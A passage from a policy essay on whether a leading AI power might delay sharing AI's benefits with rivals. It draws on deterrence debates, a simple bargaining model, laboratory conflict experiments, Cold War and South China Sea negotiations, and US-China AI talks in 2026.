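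Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments discuss which activities they would not tolerate, agree on ways to verify what the other side is doing, and start with mild measures that can become more severe. They don't want states to sabotage each other at the first sign of progress. They think rivals have a strong incentive for sabotage anyway, and that these steps would make it more predictable. *The Manhattan Trap* supports part of this reasoning, arguing that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply a higher risk of war between great powers.

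### What the critics say

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a state from pursuing its AI programme. A state that halted its programme would lose about as much as if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat would prevent the attempt. The objection is also weaker if sabotage could escalate, because the leader could then lose much more than its programme.

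Another worry, raised by David Abecassis, is that an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart in 2025. If they are right, rivals have less to fear.

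Several critics point out that governments could misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but blame the risk on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the dispute is about visibility. Deterrence works if each side can see what the other is doing, so the proposal depends heavily on verification measures that states have not yet shown they would accept.

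*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is also central to a separate RAND strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI sector harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

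The trigger for an attack is the part of the sabotage argument that matters most for benefit-sharing talks. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter a bid for dominance, and their main example of an intolerable activity is an intelligence recursion. A government would not cross that line merely by being slow to share its AI profits, but it might if it used the delay to automate its AI research.

### How likely is an attack?

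In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly.

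This second finding goes against the usual picture of a desperate laggard. One possible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and is better able to protect it, while a laggard has to act on a forecast against a stronger opponent. A leader that turned down an early deal because its lead was growing might therefore attack later, when others began to catch up.

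In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation, which is a further reason to expect restraint, at least among nuclear powers. A successful first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build, and the other side could find ways around it. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

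If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind can lose markets and influence but keep its independence. Its expected loss is much smaller than Hendrycks and Khoja assume, so it has less reason to take a dangerous risk. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally can't count on the same protection, but it usually also has fewer means of attack.

But governments act on what they believe. Mueller points out that the fear of a decisive advantage could lead to an attack even if no such advantage were possible. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race.

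*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants recommended how the United States should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response needn't mean an attack, and these were judgements in an exercise, but they suggest that governments that expect a decisive advantage may act in a hurry.

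China's leaders may not share that expectation. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China might let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. It would then want American laboratories to keep running so that it could spy on them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to war if it lost hope of either stealing the best models or disrupting them. Better security could therefore prevent a lagging country from keeping up peacefully by stealing models.

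Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma in RAND's work on preventive attack. Policymakers need to understand how powerful AI might become, but those who expect it to be very powerful have more reason to consider striking first. Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He recognises that a government would struggle to follow this advice because companies have strong incentives to make large claims to investors. A leader that boasts about its growing lead to get better terms also gives its rival more reason to consider striking first.

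### How much risk can a stalling leader take?

In the running example, the leader can sign for 60 today or wait for 75 next year. Now suppose that waiting brings a chance *q* of a conflict that would leave it with only 20 next year. Waiting pays if

0.9 × [75(1 − *q*) + 20*q*] > 60

which means that *q* has to be below about 15%. Without any risk, waiting was worth 67.5. At a 10% risk it is worth 62.55, so two-thirds of the gain from waiting has gone.

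The limit depends on how much the leader has to gain by waiting and how bad the conflict would be:

| Situation | Waiting pays if the chance of conflict is below |
|---|---|
| The running example | 15% |
| Conflict leaves the leader with nothing | 11% |
| Conflict leaves the leader with 40 | 24% |
| The leader can sign for 65 today | 5% |
| The split moves only half as far as theory predicts | 2% |
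| The deal pays out every year and conflict does lasting damage | 23% |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the leader is very sensitive to risk because it has little to gain from waiting. If it could sign a binding deal for 72.5, it would do better to sign than to wait, even with no risk of conflict.

Each additional year of waiting exposes the leader to the risk of conflict again. Holding out for two years to get the 85–15 split from the earlier example is worthwhile for the leader only if the yearly chance of conflict, assumed constant, is below about 9%. A faster-growing lead would make the leader willing to accept more risk, but it would also increase the lagging party's expected loss, making conflict more likely.

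The third row shows a side effect of resilience. If the measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend left the leader with 40 after a conflict instead of 20, the leader could tolerate a 24% risk instead of 15%. It would be safer, but it could also stall when it would otherwise have signed. The effect on the lagging party is less clear. Resilience makes an attack less useful, but a lagging party that sees the leader building defences may attack before they are finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

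### Can the lagging party make the threat credible?

The leader has to believe that the lagging party would act. The lagging party gets 25 next year if it does nothing, so it will choose conflict only if conflict leaves it with more than that. A conflict that leaves the leader with 20 must therefore destroy less than 55 of the 100 that the two sides had to share. A major war between nuclear powers would destroy far more. An embargo or a limited act of sabotage might destroy less than 55, but the leader would probably lose less from either.

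A lagging party that doesn't want a war can also threaten to take steps that risk one. Fearon compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker.

Suppose the lagging party begins a confrontation that has a 16% chance of escalating out of control, in which case the lagging party ends up with nothing. That risk is just enough to make waiting a losing choice for the leader. If the leader waits anyway, the risk reduces the lagging party's expected payoff from 22.5 to 18.9. If the leader gives in and signs at 60–40, the lagging party gets 40. The confrontation is therefore worth starting for the lagging party if the chance that the leader gives in is more than about one in six.

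The threat looks fairly credible on these numbers, but the worst outcome in them is only the loss of one year's deal. A government would lose far more in a nuclear war, and is unlikely to risk one for a bigger share of AI profits. It might take the risk if it thought its survival was at stake. Stalling on limits to military AI is therefore more dangerous for a leader than stalling on a fund for poor countries.

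Covert sabotage is better suited to slowing a leader down than to making it sign a benefit-sharing agreement. Mueller observes that a state that expects its attack to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who is responsible. But a lagging party that wants an agreement has to tell the leader what would make the sabotage stop, which gives up much of the protection of secrecy.

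Most lagging parties have no realistic means of attacking a frontier developer, and the leader can ignore any hint that they might. Their remaining options are trade measures and coalitions. A country with a large market, such as India, could make AI companies' access depend on progress in the talks. Losing that access would hurt the leader much less than a war, so the leader would have to be nearly certain of losing it before it chose to sign. For example, if losing access would reduce the leader's 75 next year to 65, a 50% chance of losing it would lower the value of waiting only from 67.5 to 63. The leader would still rather wait than sign for 60, and would sign only if it put the chance above about 83%.

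## What do experiments and past negotiations show?

Governments rarely reveal how much they value the future, so researchers have tested theories of shifting power on students playing games for money. The students' choices mostly move in the direction the theories predict, but by much less. Past negotiations involve real governments and larger stakes, but it is harder to tell why the parties delayed.

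### A rising player and a declining one

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned Fearon's model of a rising state into a game. Two anonymous students divided a resource worth $1 in each period. Player A offered player B a share. If B rejected it, a computer drew a winner, who kept the whole resource for the rest of the game, and both players paid 20 cents. A was the rising side, with a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first period and 70% in every later one. Both players knew these odds.

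Tingley used two groups of 36 students. After each period, the game continued with a probability of 30% in the short-future group and 70% in the long-future group. This probability plays the role of the discount factor δ, because a payoff that may never arrive is worth less today. The theory makes opposite predictions for the two groups:

| | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Value to B of rejecting the first offer | $0.80 | $2.13 |
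| Most that B could expect by accepting | $1.07 | $1.56 |
| Prediction | A offers $0.73 and B accepts | B rejects any offer |
| First offers that B rejected | 51% | 63% |
| Same, for offers of $0.70 or more | 35% | 61% |

The theory therefore predicts a gap of 100 percentage points, while the actual gap was 12. A gap of 12 points or more would appear about 8% of the time if the length of the future made no difference. The rejection rates in the table are from the students' second run through all their opponents. In their first run, 55% of first offers were rejected in the short-future group and 54% in the long-future group.

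Low offers explain part of this. In the short-future group, A offered an average of 56 cents in the first run and 63 cents in the second, so B often had good reason to refuse. Among offers of 70 cents or more, the gap grows to 26 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. In both groups, B almost always refused offers of less than half.

The students moved closer to the theory with practice, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the game at first. Tingley also ran the long-future version with a game theory class, half of whom had already heard a lecture on repeated games that covered the standard argument that repetition encourages cooperation. The students who had heard the lecture were not noticeably more cooperative. They were about 9% more likely to reject the first offer, but the margin of error included no effect.

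### Fighting to escape an armed peace

In Tingley's game, B fights because its position is about to get worse. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) found that a longer future also encourages conflict between two equally strong players.

In the experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs for 100 points a round. If both players chose to settle, they split the points equally, but each spent 30 points every round on the equivalent of arms, leaving 20. If either chose conflict, it destroyed 30 of the 100 points, each player spent 30 on arms, and a random draw decided the winner. The winner netted 40 points that round and 100 in every later round, with no further spending on arms. The loser lost 30 points that round and got nothing afterwards.

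Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that conflict is worthwhile if the future is long enough. Here, it is worthwhile when the chance of another round is above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from conflict | Choices in favour of conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

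At least a third of the choices in the last two rows were to settle. Settlements were still rare because both players had to choose to settle, and one player could start a conflict alone.

The students seem to have responded more to whether conflict brought an average gain than to the size of that gain. Between the last two rows, the average gain from conflict grew from 15 points to 75, but the share of students choosing conflict rose by only 3 percentage points. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that attitudes to risk may explain some of the variation, since conflict, unlike settlement, is a gamble.

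The averages also hide large differences between students. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), reports that 39 of the 72 students chose conflict more often in both longer games than in the one-round game. Five students never chose conflict and three always did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52 students said a longer future had made them more willing to fight. Of these, 35 had behaved as the theory predicts, compared with 4 of the other 20.

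An AI agreement that left both sides racing would resemble the armed peace in this game. But conflict is attractive in the game because it removes the loser permanently. Trade restrictions that set a rival back by a year would not end the AI race, so the winner would still have to keep spending on it.

### What a binding promise changes

A promise to share later should prevent conflict if it binds the rising side. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this with 230 students in Nanjing.

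Their game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer in each stage, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20 tokens from both stages. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage, and had no reason to give anything in the second. Abbink and colleagues compared this with a version that lowered the declining player's initial chance to 70%, and with one in which the rising player had to commit to both offers at the start:

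| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 11 | Always fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | Never fight | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding offers | 11 | Never fight | 44.3% |

Both changes reduced conflict, but neither came close to eliminating it.

The students seem to have understood the commitment problem. In the basic version, the rising player could announce a plan for the second stage but was free to change it. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to ignore the announcements, because rising players who reached the second stage offered only about half a token out of 10 on average.

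Many rising players tried to make up for this by paying early. In the basic version, 54% of first-stage offers were for all 10 tokens, the most the rules allowed. The declining player still fought after 47% of these offers, compared with 25% in the version with the smaller shift. Paying early therefore helped, but less when the coming shift in power was larger.

The size of a binding offer also mattered. The declining player fought 32% of the time when the rising player committed to at least 11 tokens in total, and 60% of the time when it committed to fewer. In 42% of cases, the rising player offered fewer than 11 tokens although it could have committed to more. A leader that can make binding commitments can still lose the deal by offering too little.

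The rising players earned an average of 3.7 tokens in the basic version and 6.1 with the smaller shift. The declining players earned 10.2 and 9.1. Growing quickly therefore seems to have hurt the rising players, because their opponents were more likely to fight before the shift. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the rising player also started out stronger in the version with the smaller shift, which would have improved its results in any fight.

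Abbink and colleagues also found less conflict when players could message each other or played the same opponent repeatedly. Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated early fights, provided the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. Lowering the cost to 1 token made fights more likely.

In the laboratory experiments of *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information is the main rival explanation for conflict, but adding it made no significant difference when power was shifting. McBride and Skaperdas see a similar pattern in civil wars. Since the Second World War, these have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough that the two sides should have learned a good deal about each other's strength.

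There is less evidence on milder forms of pressure. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment in which the declining side can use sanctions to slow its rival. In their model, trade makes both sides richer but also helps the rising side catch up faster. They expect conflict at a medium level of trade, where the shift in power is large and sanctions are weak, and peace at a high level, because the rising side then has too much to lose from sanctions.

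### From students to states

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers could change one condition, such as lengthening the time horizon or making an offer binding, keep everything else the same and see the effect. Nobody can do that with governments, which differ in many ways at once.

But none of these games lets the rising player stall. In the games run by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, the rising player makes an offer immediately, and the declining player can only accept it or fight. McBride and Skaperdas's game has no rising player. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how a lagging party reacts to a future it dislikes, but almost none about whether a leader would delay a deal to get better terms.

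The rates of conflict are also a poor guide to what governments do. Students in Nanjing fought 41% of the time in a version where they should never have fought. They earned about $10 each for an hour's work, and a bad decision cost them a few cents. A government considering war has much more to lose, but it also has advisers who can work out the consequences, which the students had to learn by playing.

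Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would react to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That seems reasonable, but his claim covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. Governments also talk to each other and meet repeatedly, and both reduced conflict in Nanjing. A war between nuclear powers would be closer to the high-cost fights that students mostly avoided, while an export ban may be closer to the low-cost ones.

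The students could also see on their screens exactly how power would shift, which no government can do in AI.

### Looking for intent in the record

To show that a government stalled deliberately, a historian needs evidence of its motive, such as an order to negotiators to play for time. A government that delayed and then gained may have delayed for other reasons and been lucky.

Such orders are rare, and leaders can be inconsistent about the future. Tingley cites the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who once said that no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment. But Bismarck grew more cautious over time, and also said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death".

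The cases historians study are also a biased sample, because when a rising side and a declining side settle quickly, there is no delay to study. Abbink and colleagues cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. The share for all power shifts may be lower, because rivals who settled early may never have been counted as challengers. Laboratory experiments avoid this bias because the researcher also records the pairs who agree at once.

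The talks on atomic energy, multiple-warhead missiles and the South China Sea can illustrate how a changing balance of power affects negotiations. But all three were slow or unsuccessful, so they can't show how often such a change delays negotiations.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and help countries use atomic energy peacefully. Other countries would give up the chance to build bombs, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its own bombs once the system was working.

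This was an early proposal for a benefit-sharing agreement. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls.

The United States was the leader, but its nuclear monopoly was temporary. Its arsenal was growing, but the Soviet Union's position without a deal would soon improve far more, when it built its first bomb. How urgent a deal looked to Washington depended on when that would happen. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, while several scientific advisers expected it to take fewer than five.

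The case that the Americans stalled is weak. In July, President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. This explains why the Americans wanted to disarm last, but it doesn't show that they were waiting for better terms. Baruch also pressed the commission to vote before the end of the year, which suggests that he was not trying to delay. A more plausible criticism is that he asked for too much. The ban on vetoes was bound to offend Moscow, and some American officials thought so at the time.

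The Soviet side had a stronger motive to stall. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, long before Baruch's proposal, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without result until 1948.

This timing is equally consistent with a Soviet government that was prolonging talks until it had a bomb and with one that would never have accepted foreign inspectors or an American monopoly during the transition, however long the talks lasted. Historians still disagree about whether either proposal was a serious offer. The crash programme is good evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb, but not of what terms, if any, would have persuaded him to stop.

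The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, after which it could negotiate as a nuclear power. By then the United States had well over a hundred bombs, up from about ten in 1946. Each side was better able to do without an agreement than before, but both had to pay for an arms race.

Some Americans had wanted to move sooner. In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. No one can know whether an earlier approach would have worked, since Stalin's atomic programme had already begun.

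### Multiple warheads, 1969–1972

The US-Soviet arms talks that opened in November 1969 are closer to the case of a leader whose advantage is growing. The United States had begun testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and the Soviet Union was several years behind. MIRVs let one missile send warheads to several different targets, so a country could add warheads without building more missiles.

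In April 1970, each side proposed a ban on MIRVs that suited its own position:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

A ban on MIRV tests would have preserved the American lead, because the United States had already done much of its testing. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up while keeping the American missiles out of service. Neither side accepted the other's terms, and the United States deployed its first MIRVs that June.

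The United States may have been stalling. It had turned down a chance to trade away a growing advantage. American officials also had reason to expect that Moscow would refuse inspectors, so a proposal that required them was unlikely to stop the programme. On this reading, the offer was mainly for show. The government had a reason to look willing, because the US Senate had voted 72 to 6 that same month to urge a mutual suspension of new strategic weapons.

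But refusing to trade a weapon is different from waiting to trade it for more. The American military wanted MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences and to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles. On-site inspection also had a real purpose, since a satellite can count missile silos but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. If he meant it, the delay was more a failure to look far enough ahead than a plan. But the remark was also convenient for him, because the Soviet Union was catching up by then.

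In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target). It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The difference was easier for the United States to accept because its missiles could carry more warheads.

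The Soviet Union responded by building its own MIRVs, which it tested in 1973 and deployed within a few years. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, and the biggest could carry up to ten warheads, so the technology eventually made Soviet land-based forces more threatening. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the United States' land-based missiles.

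The United States gained for a few years and then lost much of what it had gained. That doesn't prove it missed a good deal, because there may have been no terms in 1970 that both sides would have signed. The Soviet proposal had no reliable means of verification, and the Soviet government showed little sign of wanting to stop its own research while it was behind.

### The South China Sea

China and several of its neighbours claim overlapping parts of the South China Sea. In 2002, China and the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a declaration that promised restraint and said they would work towards a code of conduct. The declaration was not legally binding. They took until 2011 to agree on guidelines for carrying out the declaration, and began formal consultations on the code in 2013. In 2023, they set a target of finishing the code within three years.

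China's position improved greatly during this time. Its navy and coast guard grew much faster than its neighbours'. Between 2013 and 2015, it also turned seven reefs into artificial islands totalling about 13 square kilometres and built military runways on several of them. A code that froze construction in 2002 would have left China in a much weaker position than one that froze it after 2015.

The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel calls China's conduct of these talks a delaying strategy. Since the time of Deng Xiaoping, Chinese leaders have said publicly that the countries should set aside the question of sovereignty and develop resources together. This is evidence that the delay was deliberate, but it doesn't establish that China wanted better terms. A government might also put off an insoluble dispute to avoid a fight over it, which is how Chinese officials describe the policy.

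Other countries contributed to the delay. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members disagree about how much to risk in a quarrel with China, partly because only some of them have claims in the South China Sea. The parties have also disagreed about which waters the code should cover and whether it should be legally binding. The talks would probably have been slow even if China had wanted an early agreement. Chinese government records might show which explanation matters more, but outsiders can't read them.

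The other claimants in the South China Sea acted in the meantime. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013, and in 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to most of the sea's resources. China rejected the ruling. Vietnam expanded its own outposts, which corresponds to racing in the AI case. The Philippines also sought outside help, signing an agreement in 2014 that gave American forces access to its bases.

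China gained the most at sea, where it can now keep ships on patrol far from its own coast. The diplomatic results are more mixed. President Duterte, who took office in the Philippines in 2016, set the tribunal's ruling aside in the hope of Chinese investment, and Chinese leaders might have seen this as a reward for patience. His successor reversed this policy, and in 2023 the Philippines opened four more bases to American forces.

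## Are AI leaders stalling now?

In late 2026, the United States looks like the leader with the most reason to stall, and China is the lagging party it would keep waiting. The United States is stalling strategically only if its lead is growing, it wants a deal eventually, and it is holding out for better terms rather than refusing for some other reason.

### Is the American lead growing?

American officials claim the United States is ahead in AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the country was leading "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage, but he thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

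Neither gives a number, and the size of the lead depends on what is measured. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Measured in time, the lead had varied between four and 14 months without clearly growing.

The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year on some test, so a seven-month lag equals about 6 points. If progress speeds up to 15 points a year, the same lag equals about 9. If the gap between the two fallbacks grew in proportion, it would rise from 20 to 30 in the running example. At a δ of 0.9, the leader would still sign a deal that pays out once, because waiting is worthwhile only if the gap passes 33. But it would delay signing a deal that pays out every year, because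 the gap then only has to pass about 24.

The gap has narrowed on another measure. Stanford University's AI Index uses scores from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. People mostly ask these chatbots everyday questions, so their votes are a poor guide to whether a model can carry out weeks of research or break into a computer network.

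The American advantage is largest in computing power. Supercomputers in the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers Epoch had catalogued by early 2025, and those in China had about 15%. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true shares could be quite different. Spending figures are harder to compare. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Chatham House, cites $98 billion of expected Chinese AI investment in 2025 and $110 billion of American investment, but the American figure counts only private money.

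The US government is trying to widen its lead over China in computing power. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese buyers can license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had ordered few while trying to develop their own chips, and guessed that China was "many years behind". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and if he is wrong, the restrictions may lead China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

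Computing power probably matters more than test scores for a deal between the two governments. China can copy ideas from American models but not the data centres that run them, and in Gan's scenario a follower with less computing power than the leader takes much longer to catch up. Computing power also determines how many people and companies a country can serve once it has a good model, and so how much it earns without a deal.

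The gap between closed and open models matters more for a country with no frontier developer, because the best open model is a large part of its fallback. In November 2024, Epoch estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, using a different method, it estimated a lag of about three months.

These estimates all predate the strongest models of 2026 and exclude anything the laboratories have not released. They do not clearly show that the overall lead was growing fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. The best argument that it is growing rests on computing power, where the United States started far ahead and is still adding restrictions. But a government decides whether to wait based on what it expects, and American officials plainly expect to stay ahead.

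### Lead first, share afterwards

Some influential people in American AI have argued openly for getting ahead before offering rivals a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought the United States and its close allies would be much safer with a lead of a year or two than with a lead of a month or two, partly because they would have time to solve safety problems.

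Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. He would make China an offer only when it was clear that the United States would win, because Chinese leaders would then know they had no better choice. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

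Aschenbrenner's plan is stalling in the strict sense, because it delays the offer until China has little to fall back on if it refuses. He hoped the offer would also discourage a last-minute attempt at sabotage. But China would have no offer in the years before that, when it would have the most reason to race or to disrupt American projects.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage by building AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior while offering the benefits to more and more countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

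Amodei's coalition would start sharing benefits earlier than Aschenbrenner's, but with friendly countries. Each country that joined would leave adversaries with one fewer partner, and so with a worse alternative to a deal. China would therefore get worse terms the longer it stayed out, even if the technical lead stopped growing.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 resembles the first half of these proposals because it aims to export American AI to allies and deny advanced chips to adversaries. But the allies would be customers, and the plan includes no later offer to China. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China.

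By September 2026, Amodei was arguing for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. These steps don't divide the benefits of AI, but a leader that agreed to slow down would extend its lead by less, and so gain less by delaying a benefit-sharing agreement.

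The 2024 essays show that people close to the technology saw the appeal of waiting to bargain. They are weak evidence about the government, which has adopted the goal of getting ahead but not the promise to share the benefits afterwards.

### What the two governments have negotiated

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that such talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Washington therefore has a reason to hold talks whether or not it wants a deal.

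The first US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the chairs. Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

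Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the official statements compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China used the ordinary term. The White House promised another exchange by November, and China promised one in November.

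In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the next talks, where he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

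Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

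The November exchange was separate from this meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November, and as of 24 November it had not yet taken place. Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Sharing the benefits of AI is not among the reported subjects of any of these talks. The official description mentions exchanging views about benefits, but that is very different from dividing them. Experts who spoke to VOA expected the two countries to discuss how to report incidents, not technological cooperation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

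Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve discussions. This is consistent with stalling, because a stalling leader has no reason to avoid every agreement. Both countries gain from knowing that a cyberattack was an accident, and the gain hardly depends on who is ahead. Waiting would not improve the terms of an incident channel, so even a leader that wanted to delay a larger deal should agree to the channel quickly.

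Setting up the channel will take time for ordinary reasons. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system.

Chip sales are the closest thing the United States and China have to a bargain over AI benefits. The United States sells China limited access to computing power by licensing the H200, and it can stop the sales at any time. The two governments discuss chips and the AI dialogue in the same talks as tariffs and farm exports, so they could trade concessions across these subjects. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

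### Offers to everyone else

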